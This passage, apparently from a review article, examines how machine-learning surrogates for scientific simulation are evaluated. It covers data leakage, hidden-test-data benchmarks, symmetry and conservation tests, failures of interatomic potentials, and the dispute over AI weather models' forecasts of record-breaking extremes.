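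A surrogate can also speed up a solver instead of replacing it. In *NOWS* (2025), a network supplies the starting guess for a solver that improves its answer step by step. This saves less time per run than replacing the solver, but the solver still produces the final answer. The network can also train on coarse simulations and then speed up finer ones. Coarse simulations take less compute, so this lowers the break-even point.

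The formula assumes that total computing is what matters and that the surrogate works for every later run. An engineer who needs an answer within seconds may reasonably train a surrogate even if it never saves any computing. A surrogate that fails on a new wing shape needs new data and more training, and the count of runs needed to make up for that computing starts again.

### Data leakage

A fair speed comparison depends on an accurate measure of the surrogate's error. Data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training, makes the model's test score too good. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes leakage as a leading cause of errors in applications of machine learning. The published version of the survey draws on 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields, which had examined reproducibility problems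 in 294 papers.

Their taxonomy covers training and test data that overlap, inputs that the model should not have, and test cases that do not represent the question the researchers want to answer. All of these can happen in simulation. For example, a team may compute the compressed basis for its surrogate from all its solver runs before setting some aside for testing. Or it may feed the surrogate a quantity, such as the final turbulence level, that a user would know only after running the solver.

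Test cases that are too similar to the training data are harder to notice. Suppose a team saves 1,000 snapshots of one flow simulation, each differing from the next by 1%, and puts a random 20% in the test set. The chance that both neighbours of a test snapshot are also in the test set is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so about 96% of the test snapshots have at least one neighbour in the training data. A program that just looked up the nearest training snapshot would have an error of about 1% on nearly the whole test, although it had learned nothing about the flow. It could be useless on a new simulation with a different starting state.

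The remedy is to hold out whole simulations, as was done with the solver runs for NRSur7dq4. If the surrogate is meant for new shapes or higher speeds, the test set should include those too. Kapoor and Narayanan also proposed model info sheets, on which researchers explain why their results are free of leakage.

### Shared tasks with hidden test data

Even without leakage, researchers who have the test answers can get a flattering score by training a model many times and reporting only the best run. Neural networks start training from random values, so two runs of the same method can give quite different models. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained a small network 1,000 times to fit a noisy curve and then tested it partly outside the range of its training data. All the runs fitted the training data well, but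 their test errors ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. Reporting only the best run would make the method look more than twice as accurate as it typically is.

Kutz and colleagues therefore proposed that a referee keep the test data hidden and score everyone's predictions. Computer vision, speech recognition and protein structure prediction all advanced with shared tasks of this kind. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, built a first version for systems that change over time. It has two chaotic test systems: the Lorenz equations, which have three variables, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an irregular pattern of waves along a line. They also prepared real sea-surface temperature data for a public competition.

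Each method receives twelve scores per system. Two are for forecasting from clean data, four for removing noise and forecasting from noisy data, four for forecasting from very little data, and two for settings that differ from those in training. A score is 100 × (1 − relative error), so a perfect prediction earns 100, and the lowest possible score is −100. Short forecasts must match the true values point by point, while long forecasts of these chaotic systems only have to match their statistics, such as how often each value occurs.

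The table shows the average scores of four methods, together with two trivial predictions.

| Method | Lorenz | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| DeepONet | 57.8 | 7.0 |
| Reservoir computing, a random network with a trained output layer | 54.9 | 18.9 |
| FNO | 20.5 | −18.5 |
| Always predict the average | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| Always predict zero | −39.0 | 0.0 |

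On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, only five of the twelve methods did better than predicting zero everywhere. Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On this equation, reservoir computing scored 99.97 for a short forecast from clean data but −100 for a forecast from scarce, noisy data. A paper that reported only the clean forecast would have made the method look almost perfect.

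The low scores do not show that the methods are poor in general. Wyder and colleagues deliberately kept the datasets small because engineers often have little data, but small datasets limit how well large networks perform. They also point out that some of the methods, including the FNO and others in its family, were designed for other kinds of problem. Specialists may well get better results from each method, since Wyder and colleagues ran them all themselves and the public competition had no launch date when the paper appeared.

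Hidden test data prevent researchers from choosing their best run by its test score and make some kinds of leakage much harder, but they do not fix weak baselines. The framework compares the methods with each other and with trivial predictions, but not with a standard solver, and running time does not count towards the score.

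## Testing whether a surrogate obeys physical laws

Every test described so far compares a surrogate with a known answer, such as a held-out solver run. For most inputs a user supplies, nobody has that answer, and computing it would take the time the surrogate is meant to save. But scientists know some properties of the answer in advance. Water that flows into a pipe must flow out again, the mirror image of a symmetric flow is also a valid flow, and two atoms repel each other when they come very close. A surrogate that breaks one of these rules must be wrong, and a tester can detect the error by running only the surrogate.

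### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing means running a program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, applied it to a neural network that predicts the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, one time step ahead. Their mirror test has five steps:

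1. Source case: give the surrogate a flow state and record its prediction.
2. Transformed case: flip the state top to bottom, so that each point (x, y) moves to (x, −y), vertical velocities change sign and labels such as "wall" move with their points. Run the surrogate again.
3. Expected relation: flip the second prediction back. It should equal the first.
4. Tolerance: decide how large a difference counts as a violation. The limit must exceed any error that the measurement itself introduces, such as rounding.
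5. Verdict: the surrogate passes if the difference is within the tolerance. It fails only if the difference is larger and the relation really holds for this case. Otherwise the result says nothing about the surrogate.

The test checks whether S(Mx) = M S(x), where S is the surrogate, M is the mirror operation and x is the input. If two predictions that should agree differ by V, at least one is wrong by at least V/2, but the test cannot show which.

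On the recorded test flow, the surrogate's median one-step error was about 2.2%, while its median mirror violation was 74%, about 34 times as large. Because the two percentages refer to different quantities, Li and colleagues describe the gap as roughly an order of magnitude. Even a perfect surrogate would have shown some violation, because the cylinder sat slightly off centre and the mesh points did not line up with their mirror images. The measured violation was about four times what the team attributed to this mismatch.

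The researchers tested a network on a perfectly symmetric mesh of an empty channel. Two predictions that should have matched under mirror symmetry differed by 110% of the size of the prediction itself. A network of a quite different design also failed the test. This is good evidence that the networks had not learned mirror symmetry, but an empty channel is unlike their training data, so the 110% is a poor guide to the size of the violation in ordinary use.

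The surrogate did pass a simpler test, in which the team renumbered the mesh points without moving them. The network's design guarantees identical predictions after renumbering, so this result mainly confirms that the surrounding software works.

Conservation can be hard to test. In an incompressible fluid, the flow into any small region must equal the flow out, but the team's formula for measuring the imbalance gave a clearly non-zero result even for the solver's own data. The team reported that they could not tell whether the surrogate conserved mass. They could only check that its imbalance was no more than 50% worse than the solver's, and it was well within that limit. On simpler problems with periodic boundaries, where they could set a sound limit, six Fourier neural operators failed a conservation test in all 24 cases, although they passed all 24 tests of whether shifting the input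 shifts the output.

A tester also has to check that a relation applies to the system being tested. Li and colleagues turned to high-speed air flow over a wing, where the density varied by a factor of about 2.25, so the rule for incompressible fluids did not hold. The wing also met the air at an angle, which broke mirror symmetry. Reusing the cylinder tests unchanged would have produced two false failures. Language models are not yet much help in choosing relations. Three of them proposed 25, and a panel of other models applying the team's criteria accepted only four without reservation.

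### Why forces must come from an energy

The most developed tests of this kind are for interatomic potentials, which give the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Machine-learned potentials are surrogates for quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory (DFT), and the latest "universal" ones cover most of the periodic table. In a molecular dynamics simulation, a program repeatedly computes the forces and advances the atoms by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). This is a rollout, so errors can build up as the earlier bound describes.

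In nature, the force on atom i is the downhill slope of a single energy function E of all the atomic positions:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ.

This is what keeps the total energy H, kinetic plus potential, constant in an isolated system. By Newton's second law, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = Σᵢ vᵢ · (Fᵢ + ∂E/∂rᵢ),

where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i. The bracket is zero if the forces are the slope of E. If a potential instead predicts a force with an extra part gᵢ, the total energy changes at the rate Σᵢ vᵢ · gᵢ, and the simulation heats up or cools down for no physical reason.

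An extra force introduced by a surrogate does little harm to energy conservation if it is the slope of some other energy function, because the simulation then conserves a slightly different energy. If it is not, an atom can travel round a loop and return with more energy than it started with. For example, a stray force of 0.01 electronvolts (eV) per ångström that always points along a circular path 6 ångströms long adds 0.06 eV on each lap, more than twice the typical thermal energy at room temperature (0.026 eV). This force would barely change the average force error. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) report in *ILMlip* average errors of 0.067 to 0.123 eV per ångström for their own universal potentials on a varied set of test structures.

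Developers can rule out such loops by having the network predict only the energy and then differentiating it to get the forces. Some instead have the network output the forces directly, which is faster because it skips a pass through the network. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark, tested both designs in simulations that started at 1,000 kelvin with no heat added or removed, so total energy should have stayed constant. With two direct-force models, ORB and Equiformer, the simulations moved toward structures less and less like the training data, and the energy drifted more as they did. Models that differentiate an energy showed little sign of either problem. The paper also cites earlier work in which direct forces disrupted thermostats, the algorithms that hold a simulation at a fixed temperature.

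They also ran a version of the mirror test, rotating a structure and checking whether the predicted forces rotated with it. Most of the models have this rotational symmetry built in and passed perfectly. Two versions of ORB, which had to learn it from data, did well on familiar structures and worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Failures that average errors hid

Researchers usually rank potentials by their average error in energy and force on held-out DFT calculations. *MLIPAudit* (Wehrhan, Walewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of three potentials that had very similar force errors but performed quite differently when used to find stable structures. The paper attributes such gaps to the training data, which mostly contain structures near equilibrium, while simulations repeatedly move atoms into arrangements that the data hardly cover.

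*MLIP Arena* tests the shape of the energy function without comparing it to DFT results. Its developers squeezed and stretched 1,000 crystals and computed the energy at 21 volumes. The energy should fall to a minimum and then rise, so its slope should change sign exactly once. The slope changed sign 1.04 times on average for the best model and 1.32 times for ORBv2, so ORBv2's curves often had extra bumps. The developers also moved pairs of identical atoms together and apart. Some potentials have "holes" at short range, where the energy drops when it should climb steeply, so atoms can collapse into each other.

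Many of the models that ranked highest on crystals did poorly on these pairs. The developers suggest that errors in the interactions between atoms cancel out inside a crystal. If so, a good score on crystals is partly luck and may not carry over to surfaces, gases or chemical reactions, where atoms have fewer neighbours. When the developers raised the simulated pressure to 500 gigapascals (GPa), about five million atmospheres, simulations using ORBv2 and many earlier models could not continue. *From Evaluation to Design* describes a less computationally demanding test for artificial bumps. The test stretches and compresses individual bonds, and its developers used the results to redesign a potential.

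*MOFSimBench* (Kraß, Huang and Moosavi, 2025) compared more than 20 potentials with DFT on practical tasks. Most of the test materials were metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that engineers hope to use to capture carbon dioxide. The first task was to move the atoms in 100 structures until the forces vanished. Two direct-force models, orb-d3-v2 and eqV2-OMsA, did not finish within 5,000 steps on 85% and 96% of the structures, respectively, because small fluctuations in their forces kept the atoms from settling. Their average errors in the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, were 72 and 11 GPa, compared with 2.6 GPa for the best model.

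A newer version of orb, which computes forces by differentiating an energy, predicted the volume to within 10% for 89% of the structures, compared with 39% for orb-d3-v2. The newer version also had better training data, so the change in how forces are computed may not explain all of the improvement. But eqV2-OMsA was trained on the same large dataset and still failed to settle, so its directly predicted forces are the more likely cause of that failure.

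Kraß and colleagues then compared their results with rankings on Matbench Discovery, a popular benchmark by Riebesell et al. (2025) that measures how well a model distinguishes stable crystals from unstable ones. The correlation was close to zero. Accuracy in predicting how well a crystal conducts heat correlated much more strongly with their results, perhaps because heat conduction depends on the curvature of the energy function and not only on its value at the minimum.

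In the benchmark, the best universal potentials beat the classical force fields that researchers have long used for these materials. The classical force fields got the volume right for only 62% of the structures.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) turns checks of this kind into a standard suite, PESCERT, which its developers have applied to potentials from 21 model families. According to Hänseroth and Dreßler, it tests fourteen properties that any physical energy function must have, including energy conservation, correct behaviour under rotation, and smoothness. Six of their own potentials scored between 0.89 and 0.93 overall, where 1 is presumably a perfect score. Hänseroth also helped develop PESCERT, so the assessment is not independent.

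One of their results suggests that the suite can reveal faults that a benchmark score might not. They averaged the weights of ten training runs, a common way to improve a network. In one version of their model, this changed the Matbench Discovery score only from 0.841 to 0.842. In a sister version, the averaged model failed PESCERT's stress consistency test, which the single model had passed. Stress, like force, should follow from the energy, so the averaged model could give wrong results in simulations where a crystal can change shape.

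### Softening and newer training data

When an atom in a stable structure is displaced by a small distance x, the energy rises by roughly ½kx², where k is the stiffness. Potentials trained mainly on structures near equilibrium tend to underestimate k, an error researchers call softening. An atom's vibration frequency is proportional to √k, so a stiffness 20% too low gives frequencies about 11% too low (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). The predicted material is then too easy to compress, and its heat capacity is too high because slower vibrations take up heat more readily.

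Kraß and colleagues saw both effects. MACE-MP-0a, trained only on the Materials Project, a large DFT database, tended to underestimate the bulk modulus. MACE-OMAT-0, a network from the same family trained on OMat24, showed no such trend. OMat24 contains 118 million structures, many of them far from equilibrium. Models trained on OMat24 still overestimated heat capacity, but by less.

*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) reports a similar change in shear stiffness, a material's resistance to changing shape. Three older models predicted typical shear stiffnesses of 0.48, 0.71 and 0.73 times the DFT reference value. At 0.48, shear waves would travel about 31% too slowly. Four other models came within 3% of the reference.

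One of those four, MACE-MPA, was not trained on OMat24. It was trained on the Materials Project and part of another database, Alexandria, which Kraß and colleagues describe as mostly equilibrium structures. Training on far-from-equilibrium structures clearly helps, but this case suggests that a larger and more varied set of mostly equilibrium structures can also remove much of the softening.

Hart and Pursley first had to rule out a fault in the comparison. Their reference database, AFLOW, had applied a correction for strongly interacting electrons to 78% of the compounds with elastic data. The Materials Project applies it to far fewer compounds, so in many cases the models had been trained on data calculated differently from the reference values. When the researchers kept only the roughly 795 compounds without the correction, the correlation between predicted and reference shear stiffness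 rose for every model, for example from 0.76 to 0.88 for CHGNet, the softest of the three older models. The stiffness ratios above come from this subset, so softening is a real error in the older models, but the mismatch between the databases caused some of the scatter around it.

### When the reference data are wrong

In the rest of their study, Hart and Pursley warn against blaming the model too quickly. They tested fourteen universal potentials on about 1.45 million ordered alloys and related structures from AFLOW that none of the models had trained on. They also measured how much AFLOW differs from two other DFT databases on the same crystals. AFLOW and one of these, Alexandria, typically differ by 5.8 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an eV). The average difference is 16.4 meV per atom because the databases differ by far more on a small share of the crystals. A model that differs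 from AFLOW by about 16 meV per atom on average is therefore as close to it as another careful set of calculations.

In the usual ranking, eqV2 had the lowest average error, at 18.3 meV per atom, compared with 25.5 for eSEN. Each model had started from AFLOW's relaxed geometry and moved the atoms until the forces it predicted vanished. eqV2, which predicts forces directly, gave forces of almost exactly zero at AFLOW's geometry, so it hardly moved the atoms. The other models moved them towards their own slightly different minima, which increased their errors. When Hart and Pursley scored all the models at AFLOW's geometry without moving any atoms, eqV2's error was 14.4 and eSEN's was 14.8, reducing eqV2's lead from about 7 meV per atom to 0.4.

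The drift is still a weakness in the other models, since a user with a new material must let the atoms move. But eqV2 avoided it here by starting from the correct structure, and a closely related eqV2 model failed to settle for 96% of Kraß and colleagues' structures. Even so, eqV2 stayed slightly ahead of eSEN at classifying stable structures after the correction.

The researchers also looked for cases where eight models agreed closely with each other but differed from AFLOW by more than 0.3 eV per atom. They found 15,278. Some of the gap could come from the reference energies of the pure elements, which databases set differently. Allowing for this left 10,861 cases. They then looked for the same crystals in Alexandria.

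| Outcome | Structures |
|---|---|
| Alexandria agrees with the models, so AFLOW is probably wrong | 3,151 |
| Alexandria agrees with AFLOW, so the models are wrong | 643 |
| Alexandria has no matching structure | 7,067 |

So in the cases Alexandria could settle, AFLOW was wrong 83% of the time. Several of the models had been trained on Alexandria, which could have biased the result, but the figure was still 80% when the researchers repeated the test with six older-generation models, only one of which had been trained on any of that database. The researchers also found 426 errors in Alexandria, most of them for crystals where it had missed a magnetic state.

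The 643 confirmed errors are a minimum, because the search could only find errors that all eight models shared. There would also be about 1,200 more if the models were wrong as often in the unsettled cases as in the settled ones. The confirmed errors were concentrated among compounds of heavy metals such as platinum and iridium, where the eight models gave nearly the same wrong answer.

Some apparent disagreements over reference data were actually model errors. MACE-MPA predicted an energy for one collapsed iron crystal that was 0.94 eV per atom below that of every physically sound form of iron. The benchmark measures each compound's energy relative to the lowest energies the model predicts for the pure elements, so this one error distorted the scores of all iron compounds. Screening out the bad reference cut the model's average error from 48.2 to 33.0 meV per atom.

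### Faults that pass every test

A surrogate can obey every rule tested and still be wrong. Li and colleagues deliberately put ten faults into their cylinder-flow software, and the mirror, conservation and renumbering tests together caught five of them. The tests missed a fault that multiplied the predicted change in the flow by a constant, even when the constant was 4, because it changed the original prediction and its mirror image in the same way.

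Another fault set the vertical velocity to zero everywhere. This prediction is badly wrong but symmetric, since the mirror image of zero is zero, and none of the tests detected it. When the team zeroed only 99% of the points, the renumbering test caught the fault in all six trained versions of the surrogate. Li and colleagues conclude that the tests cannot detect such a fault when it shares their symmetries.

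An interatomic potential can also obey physical laws and still be inaccurate. If its energies are all 20% too small, its forces are still the exact slope of an energy function, its simulations conserve energy, its energy curves are smooth and its atoms repel at short range. But every material it describes is too soft. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) used several potentials to search for the stable structures of 15 elements, and found that a smoother energy function did not necessarily give more accurate energies.

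Hänseroth and Dreßler found that their potentials scored well on PESCERT but predicted densities for molten alkali chlorides that were 11% to 18% below measured values. Part of the error comes from the reference data, which leave out dispersion, a weak attraction between atoms. A potential that reproduced those data perfectly would conserve energy and respect every symmetry but still predict densities that are too low.

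## Weather and climate surrogates outside their training record

Record-breaking weather occurs every year, giving researchers regular chances to test surrogates outside their training record. When a town has its hottest July day on record, a surrogate trained on earlier decades has to predict a temperature its training data never contained for that place and month. Researchers can compare the forecast with reference data soon afterwards. In 2026 three teams did this on a large scale and reached conflicting conclusions.

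### The record-breaking test

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, defined records separately for each point on a global grid and each calendar month. They took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, the reanalysis on which most weather surrogates train, and counted any later value beyond one of these limits as a record. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records were about 0.09% of that year's temperature values, and they came from far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break the record at many neighbouring points.

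The team tested three surrogates, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three surrogates were better on wind. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The team found the same pattern in 2018.

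The surrogates forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they forecast fewer records than occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the surrogates behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Such a cap would make surrogates least reliable in the events for which people most need warnings. HRES solves equations that have no such limit, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records.

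Two replies followed in October 2026, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Both teams argued that much of the apparent failure came from how the comparison was set up, and both tested newer surrogates that forecast probabilities.

### Two versions of the truth

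Most grid points have no thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against reference data that are partly the product of a model. One such dataset, ERA5, comes from an older version of ECMWF's forecasting model with a grid spacing of about 31 km. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the atmospheric state from which each HRES forecast starts, and comes from a newer version with a spacing of about 9 km. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring the surrogates against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0, to avoid penalising a forecast for differences between the two datasets.

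Van Velthoven and colleagues recalculated the 2020 errors on a coarser grid and scored every forecast against both references. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts made two days ahead, on the records found in ERA5.

| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
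| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Under Zhang and colleagues' convention, HRES would easily beat the surrogates on heat, with an error of 0.87 against their 1.42 to 1.48. When all four models are scored against the same reference, HRES is the worst if that reference is ERA5 and the best if it is HRES-fc0. The ranking for cold records reverses in the same way. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either reference.

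The mixed convention helps HRES on heat because the two datasets often disagree about what was a record. Of the 7,754 ERA5 heat records in this sample, only 2,548 were also records in HRES-fc0. So in about two thirds of the cases, HRES was compared with a value that did not break the record. Its error on these supposed records (0.87 °C) was slightly lower than its error over the whole year (0.96 °C). On a finer grid in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found better agreement, but only 51% of ERA5's heat records were also records in HRES-fc0.

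Neither reference is neutral, because these surrogates start their forecasts from ERA5 and HRES starts from HRES-fc0. Zhang and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by also comparing HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring all of them against HRES-fc0. HRES was ahead again. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, so any data leakage should have helped GraphCast.

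### Selecting cases by their outcome

The replies also object to testing forecasts only on days when a record occurred. Nobody can identify those days in advance, and testing only on them makes even a perfect forecast look too cautious.

Suppose that the temperature's departure from normal is Y = P + U. Today's weather determines P completely and says nothing about U. The two parts are independent, average zero and have the same distribution, so their variances are equal. The best possible forecast of the average outcome is P, which is neither too high nor too low over the year as a whole. Now take only the days on which the temperature was y degrees above normal. Because P and U are interchangeable, each accounts for half of the total on average:

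E[P | Y = y] = y/2.

The perfect forecast averages only 5 °C above normal on days that were 10 °C above normal, and 7 °C above on days that were 14 °C above. The shortfall grows linearly with the size of the extreme, although nothing caps the forecast. Zhang and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of a cap. The argument applies to GraphCast and similar surrogates because they learn to predict the average outcome.

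The size of the effect depends on how much of the weather is unpredictable. If both parts follow normal distributions, the shortfall is

y · Var(U) / (Var(P) + Var(U)).

When U contributes only 5% of the variance, as it might in a good short-range forecast, the forecast for a 10 °C extreme is only 0.5 °C too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for given information, a perfect forecast of the average falls short on the selected cases, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Their proof establishes the direction of the effect but not how much of the measured error the effect explains.

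Outcome selection does not, however, explain why HRES did better than the surrogates. HRES follows a single possible course of the weather, so a perfect version of it would predict P + U′, where U′ has the same distribution as U but is independent of it. On the days that turned out 10 °C above normal, U′ still averages zero, so this forecast also averages 5 °C. Wessel and colleagues argue that selecting observed records favours a single run such as HRES. They point out that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble of 50 parallel forecasts for more than 80% of heat records. But a run drawn at random from the ensemble should be warmer than its average only about half the time. Other differences, such as the finer grid of HRES, probably contribute.

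Outcome selection does reward exaggeration, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, a forecaster who always predicted 2P would be right on average on the extreme days but would have twice the mean squared error over the whole year. HRES's wind forecasts may benefit from this. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' sample, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records two days ahead, while ERA5 contained 2,676. HRES correctly forecast 43% of the ERA5 records, about twice the surrogates' share, but only 25% of its predicted records occurred, compared with 50% to 70% for the surrogates. However, HRES-fc0 contains 5,096 wind records, so HRES did not forecast too many relative to that reference.

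Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. It also did better when they counted missed records and false alarms over all cases. The check on jointly forecast records covers only one surrogate, leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, and uses HRES-fc0 as the reference. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check with the standard GraphCast, the result for heat again depended on the reference. GraphCast's error was 1.07 °C against ERA5, compared with 1.31 °C for HRES, but 1.09 °C against HRES-fc0, compared with 0.90 °C for HRES.

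### Forecasts that give probabilities

Forecasting the average is a greater handicap at longer lead times, when more of the weather is unpredictable. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six surrogates on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the lowest global temperature error, 8% below the error from predicting the seasonal normal. But over most of the globe its forecasts varied 25% to 75% less than real temperatures, and its error rose by 30% during extreme heat. Forecasts from ECMWF's surrogate, AIFS, varied more realistically and had the lowest error in the heatwaves. ECMWF's physics-based forecast still identified more of the extreme heat than any surrogate.

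An ensemble avoids this disadvantage by producing many possible outcomes instead of one average. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 30% probability of a new record. Researchers can score that probability with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if a new record occurred and 0 if not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a new record occurs and 0.09 if not, and lower scores are better. The score covers every day in the sample, so false alarms count as well as misses.

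Van Velthoven and colleagues also used a score that takes the size of the extreme into account:

∫ᵣ^∞ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz.

Here r is the old record, x is the observed value, and F(z) is the forecast probability of a value of at most z. The term 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The integral starts at r, so the score depends only on how the forecast divides probability among values beyond the record.

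Four ensemble surrogates were compared with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022, with ERA5 as the reference for all of them. Two days ahead, the surrogates scored 18% to 34% better on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to between 2% and 10% for heat and between 9% and 17% for cold. On wind records, three of the surrogates were 16% to 19% better two days ahead, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. Two of those three lost their lead in ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the old record.

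For heat, the surrogates' lead grew as the team raised the threshold further above the old record, the opposite of what a cap would suggest. At the highest threshold the team analysed in detail, the surrogates scored 55% to 62% better on forecasts two days ahead. But only 28 observed values exceeded that threshold, and much of the gain came from days without a record. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. On the 28 cases themselves, the full forecast of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based one. Fewer false alarms improve warnings but are weak evidence that a surrogate can predict the extreme values themselves.

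Wessel and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the surrogates on the heat records that did occur. They tested WeatherNext 2 and GenCast up to five days ahead in 2022, with HRES-fc0 as the reference. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the surrogates. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's past errors, removed most of its misses, leaving between 9% and 16%. For records three days ahead, the surrogates' Brier scores were still 24% and 21% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%.

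These results also depend on the reference dataset. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the surrogates' lead mostly disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records in forecasts valid at midnight UTC. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained on and started from ERA5 alone beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 but was the worst of the models against HRES-fc0.

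Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 7% better. At three and a half days, when it is daytime over most of the world's land, the gains were 19% and 16%. This is the best evidence in the dispute that the surrogates really do forecast heat better, because neither trained directly on the station data. The station data are not fully independent, though, since both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 draw on them. About half of the record temperatures at the stations were still hotter than every forecast in the surrogates' ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

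### What is still disputed

The replies make a good case that the best probabilistic surrogates now forecast heat records better than ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022. Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same historical data, and the heat results count against that prediction. But the replies do not show that surrogates can extrapolate freely, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. The main ensemble comparison in each reply covers only 2022, and only Van Velthoven and colleagues include wind. In their recalculation, HRES still has the smallest errors on observed wind records.

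The teams also disagree about how well a local record tests extrapolation. In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time, but a surrogate trained on global data had examples of 40 °C from many other places. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a study in which GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

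A more direct test is to change the training data and see whether forecasts of the same events change. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which FourCastNet, another surrogate, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Outcome selection cannot easily explain that difference, because it affects both versions of the model. The result suggests that at least some surrogates depend on comparable extremes in their training data.

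### The missing butterfly effect

A surrogate can forecast accurately and still respond to small disturbances differently from the atmosphere. In simple chaotic systems, small errors grow by a fixed factor per day. If they double daily, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller adds about ten days of useful forecast (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000), and better measurements can extend the forecast without limit.

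Reducing the initial error is thought to extend a weather forecast only up to a fixed limit, because the smallest eddies in the atmosphere change fastest. Suppose that an error takes a day to spread from medium-sized eddies to large weather systems, half a day to reach the medium-sized eddies from smaller ones, a quarter of a day to reach those from smaller ones still, and so on. However small the original error, it reaches the large weather systems within 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days. This finite limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. For the real atmosphere, researchers usually put it at roughly two weeks.

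Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirmed earlier findings that weather surrogates lack the butterfly effect. They started sets of forecasts from almost identical states and measured how fast the winds diverged. In two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the surrogates, small differences grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. The surrogates are still chaotic, but anyone who used one to estimate how far ahead weather can be forecast could wrongly conclude that better measurements would keep extending that limit.

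### Surrogates that predict the past

The same team trained surrogates to run backwards by swapping the inputs and outputs in the training data. A surrogate trained on ERA5 predicted the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. The team counted a prediction as skilful as long as its pattern of departures from normal correlated above 0.6 with the real one. In principle, running backwards should not work for long, because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time passes and a backward calculation has to recreate them. If mixing shrinks a small temperature ripple a hundredfold in a day, the backward calculation must enlarge it a hundredfold, along with any rounding error of the same size. The results blew up when Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran solvers for simpler systems backwards.

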